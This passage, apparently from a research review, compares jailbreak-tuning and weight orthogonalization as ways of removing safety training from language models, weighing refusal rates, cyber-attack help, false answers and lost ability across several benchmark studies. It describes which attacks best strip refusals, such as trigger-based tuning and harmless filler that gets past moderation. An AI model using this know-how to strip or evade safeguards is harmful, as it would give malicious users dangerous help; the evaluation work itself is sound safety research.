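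corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

This lowers A's accuracy from 40% to 20% and B's from 65% to 53%. B's product was about a third higher than A's before the correction and more than twice as high after it.

The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random, but models can also exploit clues in the wording. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed questions open to such shortcuts from WMDP's biology section, reducing it from 1,273 questions to 868. If shortcuts let a model with no relevant knowledge reach 35% accuracy, the same correction would reduce A's product to 0.07 and B's to 0.35. Shortcuts therefore matter most for models with low accuracy, whose scores may come mostly from shortcuts.

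### What the product assumes

Multiplying compliance by accuracy gives the share of requests answered correctly only if the two are independent. Suppose a model complies with half of all requests and could answer half of them correctly. The product is 0.25, but the true share is 0.5 if it complies with exactly the requests it could answer correctly, and 0 if it complies only with the others. The two are probably dependent, because a model may refuse most often on the most dangerous subjects, and its accuracy on those may be higher or lower than average.

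In the example of A and B, dependence can't reverse the ranking. The share of requests that a model both answers and gets right is at most the lower of its two rates and at least their sum minus 1. That share is therefore between 0.30 and 0.40 for A and between 0.40 and 0.65 for B, so A can at best tie with B. If two models had more similar rates, their ranges would overlap, and the product alone couldn't show which was more capable.

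These limits also assume that accuracy on the proxy questions equals accuracy on harmful requests. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than proxy questions. That error would cancel out in a comparison of two methods if it were the same for both, but it may differ because only jailbreak-tuning trains a model to answer harmful requests.

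Picking the right answer to a multiple-choice question is also much easier than writing a procedure that works. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed safeguards by fine-tuning, the models' accuracy on WMDP barely changed, but their answers to harmless open-ended questions became clearly worse, which the product would not reflect.

The question format can also affect whether a model refuses. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compared the original multiple-choice WMDP questions with open-ended versions and found that requiring a letter as the answer suppresses refusals. A model can therefore do well on the multiple-choice test and still refuse to discuss the same subjects in ordinary conversation, so a study needs to measure compliance separately, on open-ended requests.

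### Highest harmfulness under a utility limit

Hossain and colleagues handle lost ability differently. Instead of combining it with compliance in one number, they discard any attacked model that has lost too much of it. For most of the attacks they study, they try 40 combinations of settings on each model and measure two things each time: the StrongREJECT score and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. They then report:

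highest StrongREJECT score among trials where accuracy ≥ 0.9 × original accuracy

Suppose the original model gets 50% on MMLU-Pro, which sets the limit at 45%, and an attacker tries three settings.

| Trial | StrongREJECT score | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 20% | No |
| 2 | 0.85 | 46% | Yes |
| 3 | 0.80 | 50% | Yes |

The reported result is 0.85. Without the limit it would have been 0.92, from a model that had lost most of its general ability. Hossain and colleagues saw this happen with Qwen3-8B when they chose settings for the highest StrongREJECT score alone. The model's MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

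Reporting the best result from several settings reflects what a capable attacker would do. If each method gets a similar number of trials, it also makes comparisons between methods fairer, because a strong method is less likely to look weak due to poorly chosen settings.

The limit is somewhat arbitrary. In the example, trial 2 beats trial 3 even though its model has lost 8% of its accuracy and trial 3's model has lost none, and a malicious user might well prefer trial 3. The 10% limit is relative to the original accuracy, so here it allows a drop of 5 percentage points. A study that allowed a drop of 10 points would accept more damage. Hossain and colleagues measure accuracy on only 560 questions, so a model near the limit could pass or fail by chance.

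MMLU-Pro seems a reasonable guide to other general abilities. When accuracy on it fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and one test of coding also fell by that much in 79% to 89% of cases. WMDP scores moved in the same direction but by less, so some models that had lost a good deal of general ability would pass a limit based on WMDP alone.

Searching for the highest score also selects for answers that the grader overrates. Souly and colleagues had not tested whether their score stays reliable when someone optimizes for it. A utility limit excludes models that have broken down, but a model within the limit can still give fluent, detailed but false answers to harmful requests.

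## The direct comparison on six models

In Halloran's comparison, weight orthogonalization did better overall than jailbreak-tuning. It preserved more general ability, led to fewer false answers and usually produced a model that was better at attacking other models. The two methods did equally well on refusals. The study is good evidence that weight orthogonalization does less damage, at least compared with jailbreak-tuning under the one set of training settings Halloran used. Its evidence about harmful skill is weaker, partly because the cyber-attack test mainly measures willingness and because Halloran doesn't say whether the jailbreak-tuned models received their triggers during testing.

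### The models and the tests

Three of the models are instruction-tuned, which means their developers trained them to follow instructions in conversation: Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. The other three are reasoning counterparts of the same sizes: Qwen3-4B-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The numbers give the parameters in billions, so all six are small. Halloran made a jailbreak-tuned and an orthogonalized version of each and compared them with the original on these tests:

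- StrongREJECT's harmful requests ask for material that safety training should make the model refuse to give.
- AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack system, asks the model to write jailbreaks that work on another model.
- A test from Meta's CyberSecEval 3 asks for help with 1,000 tasks spread over ten parts of a cyber attack, such as gathering information about a target or avoiding detection.
- TruthfulQA asks multiple-choice questions on subjects about which many people hold false beliefs.
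- TofuEval asks for a summary of what a city council meeting said on a given topic.
- Seven tests of general ability ask questions about science, common sense and academic subjects, or give instructions that a program can check, such as a required format.

| Test | Jailbreak-tuning | Weight orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals (StrongREJECT) | Fewer on 3 of 6 models | Fewer on 3 of 6 models |
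| Attacks on other models (AutoDAN-Turbo) | Ahead in 2 of 12 pairings | Ahead in 10 of 12 pairings |
| Help with cyber attacks (CyberSecEval 3) | Ahead on none | Ahead on all 6 models, by under 1 point on three |
| False answers (TruthfulQA) | +8.9 points | +3.6 points |
| Summaries with false content (TofuEval) | +41.2 points | −1.7 points |
| General ability (seven tests) | −13.4% | −2.2% |

The last three rows give the average change from the original models.

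### Refusals

If Halloran had stopped at refusals, neither method would have come out ahead. Even this tie depends on how the grader treats bad answers. StrongREJECT's small fine-tuned grader, which Halloran used, gives a single score and no separate verdict on whether the model refused. Because Souly and colleagues designed the score to be zero for useless answers as well as refusals, a refusal rate based on this grader can include garbled answers from a model that was willing to help. That would probably count against jailbreak-tuning more often, since it damaged the models more. (Halloran also gives the number of requests as 323, but the published set has 313.)

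After weight orthogonalization, models can also comply with a request without giving a harmful answer. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* used two automated graders, HarmBench and WildGuard, to score answers from models edited this way to stop refusing. Of all the answers, 16.8% were neither refusals nor harmful according to HarmBench. Among the answers that weren't refusals, HarmBench classified 75.1% as harmful and WildGuard 55.8%.

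Results also vary between edits of the same model. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) describes an attempt to stop a model from refusing legitimate work on court material. The researchers' edit raised the model's success rate on HarmBench's harmful requests from 14.5% to 55.5%. Another edit of the same model, which anyone could download, reached 82.5%. Because two edits of one model can differ this much, a three-to-three split over six models is weak evidence about which method removes more refusals in general.

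### Attacks on other models

In each round of AutoDAN-Turbo, the attacking model writes a jailbreak for a harmful request, a target model responds, and a scoring model rates the response. The system keeps approaches that raised the score and gives them to the attacking model in later rounds. The attacking model therefore has to be willing to write jailbreaks and able to follow the system's directions and use what worked before.

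Halloran tested each attacking model against two targets, for 12 pairings in total. The orthogonalized version had a higher success rate than the jailbreak-tuned version in ten of them. In six, the jailbreak-tuned version did worse than the original model with its safety training intact.

Weight orthogonalization's ten wins in twelve comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because for every model the same method won against both targets. Jailbreak-tuning won only with Qwen2.5-14B, so the result is closer to five wins in six. If the two methods were equally good and each model were an independent trial, weight orthogonalization would win at least five of six about 11% of the time.

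It is also unclear which version of Qwen2.5-14B Halloran tested. Halloran lists the model under that name, but the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) calls the instruction-tuned version Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. If Halloran used the version without instruction tuning, it would have had little safety training to remove, and jailbreak-tuning might have helped just by teaching it to answer requests. The original model scored 54.6% for following instructions, against 79.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, which fits this explanation. However, Halloran shortens other models' names too, so the missing "Instruct" may mean nothing.

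Jailbreak-tuned models may attack badly because the tuning makes them worse at following instructions, and AutoDAN-Turbo gives the attacking model many instructions to follow. This is probably not the full explanation, because jailbreak-tuning halved Qwen2.5-14B's score for following instructions, yet the tuned model still attacked both targets more successfully than the orthogonalized one.

The most successful attacker was the orthogonalized Qwen3-4B-Thinking, even though it still refused 70.6% of StrongREJECT's requests. Judged by refusals alone, it would be among the failures of weight orthogonalization. Perhaps the model rarely treats a request to write a jailbreak as harmful, and so rarely refuses one. Reasoning before it answers may also help it learn from failed attempts. Whatever the explanation, a model that refuses most direct requests for harmful material can still be useful for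 getting that material from another model.

One of the two targets also scores the attacks, and those scores guide the search for better jailbreaks. A blind spot in that model could affect both its responses and its ratings of them, which makes the success rates against it less reliable. But this should affect the two methods similarly, so it is unlikely to explain the orthogonalized models' lead.

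### Help with cyber attacks

The orthogonalized version scored higher on all six models in the cyber-attack test. If the methods were equally good, that would happen by chance once in 64 times, so there may well be a real difference. But on three models the lead was less than one percentage point. At success rates near 98%, the margin of error on a difference between two models is about 1.2 points with 1,000 requests each.

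Llama-3.1-8B already scored 98.1% with its safety training intact, so removing that training could add at most 1.9 points. The training may hardly cover these requests, or the grader may be too lenient. Either way, this result can't show how much help the model's safeguards were blocking.

A score of 98.1% is high even for this test. In *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), which introduced the test, models complied with 52% of the requests on average. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) reports results for 100 requests from a later version on three leading models of the time. GPT-4 complied with 45%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 50% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 60%. Different grading may explain part of the gap. Lukošiūtė and Swanda counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance, while Halloran had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge each answer.

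Meta's researchers designed the score to measure something closer to willingness than ability, though Halloran treats it as a measure of ability. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* describes the result as a model's "propensity" to give answers that may help an attacker. The original procedure searches each answer for signs of refusal and then has language models judge whether the rest would be helpful. The researchers checked 465 answers by hand and found that 94% of those the procedure counted as helpful were helpful, and that the procedure identified 84% of all the helpful answers. They didn't test whether the advice could be combined into a complete attack, and each request was a single message with no follow-up.

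*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), the version Halloran used, lists the test under the risk that a model will agree to help with cyber attacks. It also includes challenges that require a model to exploit software flaws. Those would have been a better test of whether an altered model had kept its skill, though models this small might have solved too few to show a difference.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda show that models can comply with far more requests than they answer correctly. They wrote 100 realistic requests for technical help in neutral language, with answers that a program could check. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 90% to 99% of them. GPT-4 and Claude gave correct answers a little over half the time, and Gemini a third of the time. These models are old and current ones would do better, but the same gap could exist in Halloran's six models, so two altered models could both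 score 98% for cyber help while one gave far more working answers than the other.

### False answers

Jailbreak-tuning made false answers more common on both of Halloran's tests, TruthfulQA and TofuEval. For TruthfulQA, Halloran averages the score on questions with one correct option and the score on questions with several, then subtracts the result from 100%. For TofuEval, each model wrote three summaries on each of 150 topics from 50 council meetings, and GPT-4o judged whether each of the 450 summaries was consistent with the meeting record. Jailbreak-tuning raised the share of inconsistent summaries by 41.2 points on average.

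Automated judges of this kind make mistakes. *TofuEval* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, found that all the automated measures of factual accuracy it tried performed "quite poorly". It appeared before GPT-4o, which may be a better judge. Random errors would tend to shrink a real difference between models, so they can't easily explain the 41-point gap. A judge biased against the jailbreak-tuned models' style could exaggerate the gap, but probably couldn't create all of it.

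The book text used as filler is a plausible cause. A model trained mostly to continue passages might add events to a council meeting instead of summarizing what happened. If so, the increase would shrink with different filler. Neither test contains harmful requests, so the figures don't measure how often an altered model gives a malicious user false information.

Weight orthogonalization lowered the TofuEval rate by 1.7 points, which is small enough to be chance. The 3.6-point increase on TruthfulQA is more credible because other researchers have found the same pattern. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, removing refusals from a model lowered its TruthfulQA score by 7.1 points, while its scores on two tests of knowledge and common sense and one of instruction-following changed by at most one point. The edited model's summaries were more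 faithful in one respect, as graders found that it toned down the content in 3.7% of them, compared with 12.3% for the original model. An orthogonalized model may therefore be somewhat more prone to popular misconceptions without being worse at reporting what a document says.

### General ability

The tests of general ability give the clearest evidence for weight orthogonalization. Halloran's loss on each test is the fall in score as a share of the original score, as in the jailbreak tax. Each model's figure is the average loss over the seven tests. The figures for Qwen3-4B below are approximate because they come from the six-model averages.

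| Model | Loss after jailbreak-tuning | Loss after weight orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | about 12% | about 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.3% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14.9% | 5.5% |
| Average | 13.4% | 2.2% |

Halloran writes that jailbreak-tuning caused a larger loss than weight orthogonalization on every model, but Qwen3-4B-Thinking is an exception. More generally, weight orthogonalization's advantage is much smaller on reasoning models. The three instruction-tuned models lost less than 1% on average with weight orthogonalization and about 16% with jailbreak-tuning. For the reasoning models, the averages were 4.0% and 10.7%. This agrees with Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that removing a refusal direction does more harm to models that reason before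 they answer.

Much of the drop in scores after jailbreak-tuning comes from IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions. Llama-3.1-8B's IFEval score fell from 79.9% to 30.9%, a relative loss of 61%, compared with an average loss of 13% on the other six tests. For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, IFEval accounts for most of the difference between jailbreak-tuning and weight orthogonalization. Its IFEval score fell from 73.5% to 31.9% after jailbreak-tuning but rose to 76.5% after weight orthogonalization. On the other six tests, its average losses were similar, at 8.0% and 7.1% respectively.

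IFEval arguably deserves this much weight because it is closer than the other six tests to how a person would use a model. Halloran presented the questions in those six as plain text, because formatting them as a conversation lowered every model's scores, so they measure mostly what a model knows. Someone seeking help with a harmful task needs a model that does what they ask. But IFEval checks details such as format and length, and a person could tolerate a model that ignores those if the substance of its answers were good.

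Jailbreak-tuning also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by more than 10% of its original value on at least four of the six models. Weight orthogonalization lowered it by less than 5% on the same four. A utility limit that excluded models with a drop of more than 10% would have removed all four jailbreak-tuned models and kept the orthogonalized versions. An attacker who checked for damage might also have discarded the jailbreak-tuned models and tried other training settings.

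Other researchers' results also suggest that editing reduces a model's ability only slightly. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, the average change in ability across 42 edited models ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. The researchers made some of those models with a different editing technique, but the losses are similar in size to those Halloran found.

### A doubtful score behind the exception

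Halloran's IFEval score for the untouched Qwen3-4B-Thinking looks wrong. The study gives 38.0%, but the hosting company Featherless AI lists 87.4% in its description of the model, *Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507*. The scores for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B are much closer, with 86.8% in Halloran's study and 83.4% reported by the model's developer, Qwen.

The reasoning model may have hit a limit on output length. In its own tests, Qwen let the model write up to 32,768 tokens on most tasks and 81,920 on the hardest. Halloran kept most of the testing software's default settings. If these included a much lower limit, the software would have cut off many answers while the model was still reasoning and marked them as failures.

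This could explain part of the exception in the table. After jailbreak-tuning, the model's IFEval score was 37.4%, almost unchanged, whereas the other jailbreak-tuned models for which both scores are known lost between 44% and 61%. If cut-off answers had already lowered the original model's score, jailbreak-tuning had less room to lower it further. Without cut-off answers, a loss of a little over a fifth on IFEval would have made jailbreak-tuning the method that reduced capabilities more on this model too, provided that weight orthogonalization still left IFEval unaffected.

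The exception remains without IFEval, though. On the other six tests, the model lost 3.0% after jailbreak-tuning and 6.5% after weight orthogonalization. Its scores on two of them, a set of difficult science questions and a test of common sense, rose slightly after jailbreak-tuning. Weight orthogonalization thus seems to have reduced this model's knowledge more than jailbreak-tuning did, while the effect on its ability to follow instructions is uncertain.

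### Whether the triggers were present

A jailbreak-tuned model may refuse more requests when they don't include its trigger, and Halloran's paper doesn't report whether the test requests included one.

If the test requests lacked the triggers, the tie on refusals probably understates how much jailbreak-tuning reduces refusals. Since jailbreak-tuning did tie, either the requests included the triggers or much of the compliance carried over to requests without them.

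AutoDAN-Turbo writes the prompts that the attacking model receives, so someone would have to add the trigger to them. If Halloran didn't, the jailbreak-tuned models may have done worse than the originals in six pairings both because training had damaged them and because the trigger for their trained willingness to comply was missing. The same applies to the cyber-attack test.

This doubt applies less to the losses of general ability. An attacker has no reason to put a trigger in an ordinary question, so it makes sense to test without triggers, and a lower score reflects a change in the weights. But an attacker would include the trigger in harmful requests, and some triggers make answers even worse. The measured damage could therefore be lower than the actual damage on the requests that matter most to a malicious user.

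Rerunning the refusal, attack and cyber tests on the same jailbreak-tuned models, with and without the triggers, would settle the matter without any new training.

### Undoing weight orthogonalization with ordinary fine-tuning

Halloran judged weight orthogonalization the more dangerous method, and so also tried to reverse it by fine-tuning the six orthogonalized models on OpenHermes, a collection of 243,000 ordinary instructions with answers. Refusals increased in every model. The three instruction-tuned models recovered between 40.5% and 69.8% of their refusals, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ended up refusing more than it had before any attack.

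The edit doesn't prevent this, because later training can change the weights so that they write to the refusal direction again. It is more surprising that ordinary instructions were enough, since fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers took a model whose refusals had been edited out, trained it to be safe again, and then fine-tuned it on 400 conversations. The new safety training didn't survive, even when all the conversations were harmless. The effect of harmless fine-tuning on refusals evidently depends on the model and the data, so Halloran's result may not hold for a different collection of instructions.

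The repaired models were also worse at attacking other models, but the paper gives the average reduction in their success rate as 45.3% in one place and 37.5% in another. It also describes reductions of 32.2% and 24.4% for two reasoning models as especially strong, though both are smaller than either average. Some of these figures may be percentages of the earlier success rate and others percentage points. The direction of the change is clearer than its size, because both reasoning models ended up less successful than their untouched originals.

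The repair made three models less helpful to a cyber attacker and the other three more helpful. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can make a model better at doing what people ask, and many requests in the cyber test resemble legitimate security work that a model might not refuse anyway. For those requests, a better ability to follow instructions could outweigh the return of refusals. Halloran suggests adding training on preferred and rejected answers to cyber-attack requests, but hasn't tested this yet.

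Repairing a model by fine-tuning doesn't stop people who orthogonalize models on purpose, because they have no reason to repair their own copies and could repeat the edit on a repaired one. It might help a well-meaning person who has downloaded an edited model and wants its refusals back, or a website that hosts such models. Halloran repaired only the orthogonalized models, so the study can't show whether jailbreak-tuning is easier or harder to undo.

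### Later work

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a replication of Halloran's comparison or a reply to it. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) briefly cites it as one of several studies that remove safety training by editing a model's internal workings. The paper's experiments suggest that Halloran's results may not extend to models that take images as well as text.

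Lee and colleagues studied requests in which a picture and a question are each harmless but become dangerous together, such as a photograph of a fire and a question about where to warm one's hands. They trained two models to handle such combinations safely, then used nine standard techniques to look for a direction to remove. One of the techniques was subtracting average activations, the approach behind weight orthogonalization. Some of the directions identified dangerous combinations almost perfectly, but removing them either left the refusals in place or made the model incoherent.

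Lee and colleagues succeeded with a different way of choosing the direction. They calculated which change in the model's activations would most shift it from refusing to complying, and pushed the activations that way while the model ran. Safety scores fell by up to 65 points, and more than 98% of the answers stayed coherent. The small loss in performance that Halloran measured may therefore depend on finding a suitable direction. The standard method found one for text requests in six small models, but not for these combinations of pictures and text.

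## Benchmarks that tune each attack before scoring it

Other researchers report much milder side effects from jailbreak-tuning than Halloran did. Murphy and colleagues found that three of four OpenAI models kept their general knowledge. Hossain and colleagues searched for good settings for nearly every attack and discarded models that had lost too much ability. Among the remaining models, jailbreak-tuning usually produced the most harmful one. Neither study scored weight orthogonalization, so neither contradicts Halloran's ranking of the two methods. But their results suggest that Halloran's training settings made jailbreak-tuning more damaging than it has to be.

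### Jailbreak-tuning against plain harmful fine-tuning

Murphy and colleagues ran their full set of attacks on seven closed models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the mini version of each from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash from Google, and Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic. They ran only a few tests on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro because of cost. Most of their training data was harmless filler, meant to get past moderation.

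Three of their ten combinations of training and prompting used the original model. The first had no jailbreak in the prompt, the second had a jailbreak that appeals to helpfulness, and the third had one that asks for a cipher or an unfamiliar language. Three more combinations used the same prompts on a model after plain harmful fine-tuning. The last four used jailbreak-tuning, one for each kind of trigger.

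Jailbreak-tuning with appeals to helpfulness came close to the maximum StrongREJECT score on all seven models, with scores of 0.8 or more, and had the highest score of any attack on nearly all of them. The strongest prompt-only jailbreaks tested for comparison stayed below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. The ranking is less certain than the scores because the test had only 60 requests. The researchers could be 95% confident that this attack was the most effective only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. At the same confidence level, they could place it in the top two for Claude 3 Haiku and the top three for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

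A smaller experiment on GPT-4 helps separate the model's willingness to answer from the quality of its answers. The researchers used a lower share of harmful data, so that plain harmful fine-tuning had little effect, and gave every version the same amount of training. The last column shows the average score of the answers alone, which is each score divided by the share of requests the model answered.

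| Training of GPT-4 | Refused | StrongREJECT score | Average score of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful fine-tuning | 95% | 0.03 | 0.5–0.7 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, unrelated cue | 68% | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, cipher | 53% | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, appeal to helpfulness | 52% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style instruction | 39% | 0.46 | 0.76 |

The version trained with a cipher refused about as often as the one trained with an appeal to helpfulness, but its answers scored much lower. With the other triggers, answers scored about as well as those from plain harmful fine-tuning, or better. (The first row is a range because the model answered so few requests that rounding matters.) So a trigger doesn't necessarily make answers vaguer or less convincing, though some do. StrongREJECT doesn't measure whether the answers were correct.

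### The check on general knowledge

To see whether the attacks had damaged the models, Murphy and colleagues gave the four main OpenAI models 570 MMLU questions, ten from each of the test's 57 subjects. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before. GPT-4.1 mini scored worse, but it did so after every kind of fine-tuning. In all four models, jailbreak-tuning preserved accuracy at least as well as plain harmful fine-tuning.

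This is reasonably good evidence against a large loss of knowledge. If a model gets 80% of 570 questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 3.3 percentage points. Halloran's six jailbreak-tuned models lost an average of 7.6 points on MMLU. A loss of that size would probably have been visible here, though a loss of two or three points might not have been.

The prompts in this check evidently contained the triggers, since the results list the original models separately with and without jailbreaks. The researchers also used another model to extract each answer because the jailbreaks changed how the models presented their answers. So three models kept their knowledge even while responding to a trigger, as they would be when an attacker used them. However, the researchers left out one cipher because the models applied it inconsistently and a wrong answer could pass as a correct one.

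Extracting the answers this way also lets a model get full marks for knowing the answer even if it ignored the requested format. That is sensible for a test of knowledge, but the check can't detect a loss of the ability to follow instructions, which was the largest loss in most of Halloran's models.

MMLU is also only a proxy for harmful ability, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge. They add that this limitation matters more because their best attacks nearly reach the top of the StrongREJECT scale. Once every model is willing to help, the models differ in how well they can do it. The researchers call how to measure this ability a "critical and unsolved question", partly because a public test of advanced harmful tasks could itself serve as instructions. They also tested only questions and answers, not agents that carry out tasks.

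### A search for the best version of each attack

Murphy and colleagues used the same amount of harmful data and training in most of their comparisons. Hossain and colleagues instead tuned the settings for nearly every attack. Their benchmark, TamperBench, covers nine attacks on 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models are versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers trained to resist tampering.

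For eight of the nine attacks, they tried 40 combinations of settings on each model and reported the most harmful result within their utility limit, a fall in MMLU-Pro accuracy of at most 10% of the original value. Six of the attacks train on harmful answers:

| Attack | Mean StrongREJECT score over 21 models |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, appeal to helpfulness | 0.84 |
| Plain harmful fine-tuning, all weights | 0.82 |
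| Plain harmful fine-tuning, small set of added weights | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, unrelated cue | 0.79 |
| Plain harmful fine-tuning in French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style instruction | 0.76 |

Jailbreak-tuning with an appeal to helpfulness was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models. Of the three versions of jailbreak-tuning that Hossain and colleagues tried, only this one supports their conclusion that jailbreak-tuning is typically the most severe attack. The other two did worse on average than plain harmful fine-tuning in English. The helpfulness version's lead is also small. All three versions trained a small set of added weights, so the fairest comparison is with the plain attack that did the same, which scored 0.81.

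The small lead is consistent with Murphy and colleagues' finding that a trigger adds little when harmful data and training are plentiful. Hossain and colleagues trained only on harmful examples and searched for good settings, so plain harmful fine-tuning already scored close to the maximum.

Two of the other three attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless book text, in different ways, to imitate accidental damage. The third optimized an artificial input and left the weights unchanged. It was comparatively mild on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but it was also the only attack run without a search for the best settings, because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. We therefore can't tell from the benchmark whether its low scores reflect a weak attack or poorly chosen settings.

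Weight orthogonalization isn't among the nine attacks. Hossain and colleagues mention removing refusal directions when they discuss earlier work, and they write that TamperBench implements each type of attack they have described. But the appendix that describes each scored attack includes none that edits or removes a refusal direction. The claim that jailbreak-tuning is typically the most severe attack is therefore based on a comparison with other fine-tuning attacks and one optimized input, not with weight orthogonalization.

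For one of the specially trained models, developers simulated the removal of refusals during training so that the model would keep refusing if someone tried it. After the malicious attacks in TamperBench, nearly all of them based on fine-tuning, this model refused about as rarely as the ordinary version. The benchmark didn't test weight orthogonalization, but even if the defence works against that method, an attacker could still switch to fine-tuning.

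### What the limit allows

The limit on lost ability strongly affects these results. When Hossain and colleagues selected for harmfulness alone, plain harmful fine-tuning of all the weights cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%, so jailbreak-tuning isn't the only attack that can cause such a large loss. The researchers also examined 48 attacked models (eight attacks on each of six models) to check how scores on different ability tests vary together, and 28 of them had lost at least 10% of their MMLU-Pro accuracy.

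The benchmark reports the highest StrongREJECT score within the limit, so its results show that an attacker can get a very harmful model with a loss of at most 10%, but not how small the loss could be. On Halloran's three instruction-tuned models, weight orthogonalization lowered MMLU accuracy by less than half a percent.

### An adapted version that aims to keep answer quality

Some researchers who use jailbreak-tuning have treated its side effects as a problem to solve. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) measured how often models try to persuade people of harmful things, and wanted a version of GPT-4o without refusals. They warn that ordinary jailbreak-tuning can "dramatically change response style", because the model learns everything its training examples have in common. The risk is greater if a weaker model wrote the examples. The tuned model could then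 be willing to argue for anything but be bad at persuading people.

They therefore used an adapted procedure and withheld its details. On 100 topics in five seriously harmful categories, such as mass murder and human trafficking, the original GPT-4o refused 27% of the time on average and attempted persuasion 69%. The adapted model refused 0.4% of the time and attempted persuasion 98%.

These figures measure attempts, so they don't show whether the arguments were any good. Kowal and colleagues report that the adapted model's answers were about as good and as persuasive as the original's, and cite tests with people from their own related work. That work may be *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), in which 1,092 people talked with a jailbreak-tuned GPT-4o that raised their belief in a conspiracy theory. This suggests that a jailbreak-tuned model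 can keep much of its skill, at least at persuasion. Because the procedure is secret, nobody else can tell which change preserved that skill, or whether the same change would help with technical tasks.

The studies that favour jailbreak-tuning are not independent. Kellin Pelrine, who developed the initial idea for the method, is an author of the papers by Murphy and colleagues, Hossain and colleagues, and Kowal and colleagues, so the studies' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be. But people who know a method well are more likely to run it well, as a skilled attacker might.

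### Halloran's models under a 10% limit

Applying TamperBench's rule to Halloran's results shows how much the choice of rule matters. Halloran didn't run MMLU-Pro, so MMLU is the nearest substitute. The percentages in brackets are drops relative to the original score.

| Model | Original | After jailbreak-tuning | After weight orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.6% | 65.8% (6.8%) | 70.4% (0.3%) |
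| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.3% | 58.1% (14.9%) | 68.2% (0.1%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.6% | 66.8% (13.9%) | 77.5% (0.1%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 68.5% | 63.9% (6.7%) | 64.1% (6.4%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54.0% | 48.4% (10.4%) | 52.5% (2.8%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 73.3% | 63.6% (13.2%) | 69.7% (4.9%) |

For example, the fall for Llama-3.1-8B after jailbreak-tuning is (68.3 − 58.1) / 68.3 = 14.9%. Four of the six jailbreak-tuned models exceed the limit, and all six orthogonalized models stay within it.

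Without a limit on accuracy loss, jailbreak-tuning and weight orthogonalization tie on refusals, each leaving fewer on three of the six models. With the limit, weight orthogonalization wins on four, because the jailbreak-tuned version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused less than the orthogonalized one but lost slightly too much accuracy to count. Jailbreak-tuning still wins on the two Qwen3-4B models, where both versions pass. Hossain and colleagues also tried a 20% limit, under which all twelve altered models would pass and the two methods would tie again.

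MMLU is a lenient substitute for MMLU-Pro because a damaged model can guess more answers correctly when each question has four options instead of ten. If the 10% limit applied only to accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, all six jailbreak-tuned models would fail, and so would one orthogonalized model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with a loss of 10.1%.

One model in TamperBench that had undergone defensive training suggests that a model can lose much more accuracy on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. Its developers reported that the training lowered its MMLU accuracy from 67.3% to 54.7%, a relative loss of 19%. On MMLU-Pro, Hossain and colleagues measured 18%, against about 45% for the ordinary model, partly because the model often wrote out an answer instead of giving its letter. When they allowed for this, it scored 24%, which is still a loss of nearly half. This is a single model, and its training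 was a defense, so the ratio between the two losses may not carry over to attacks. But some of Halloran's models that pass on MMLU could plausibly fail on MMLU-Pro.

A knowledge test can miss damage to instruction-following. After jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3-4B stayed well within the limit, but its instruction-following score fell from 86.8% to 54.7%, a relative loss of 37%. Murphy and colleagues' check wouldn't have revealed a similar loss in their models. MMLU-Pro may miss such losses too. Hossain and colleagues found that instruction-following usually gets worse when MMLU-Pro accuracy falls by 10% or more, but this doesn't show how often it gets worse when accuracy stays roughly the same.

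### Why the studies disagree

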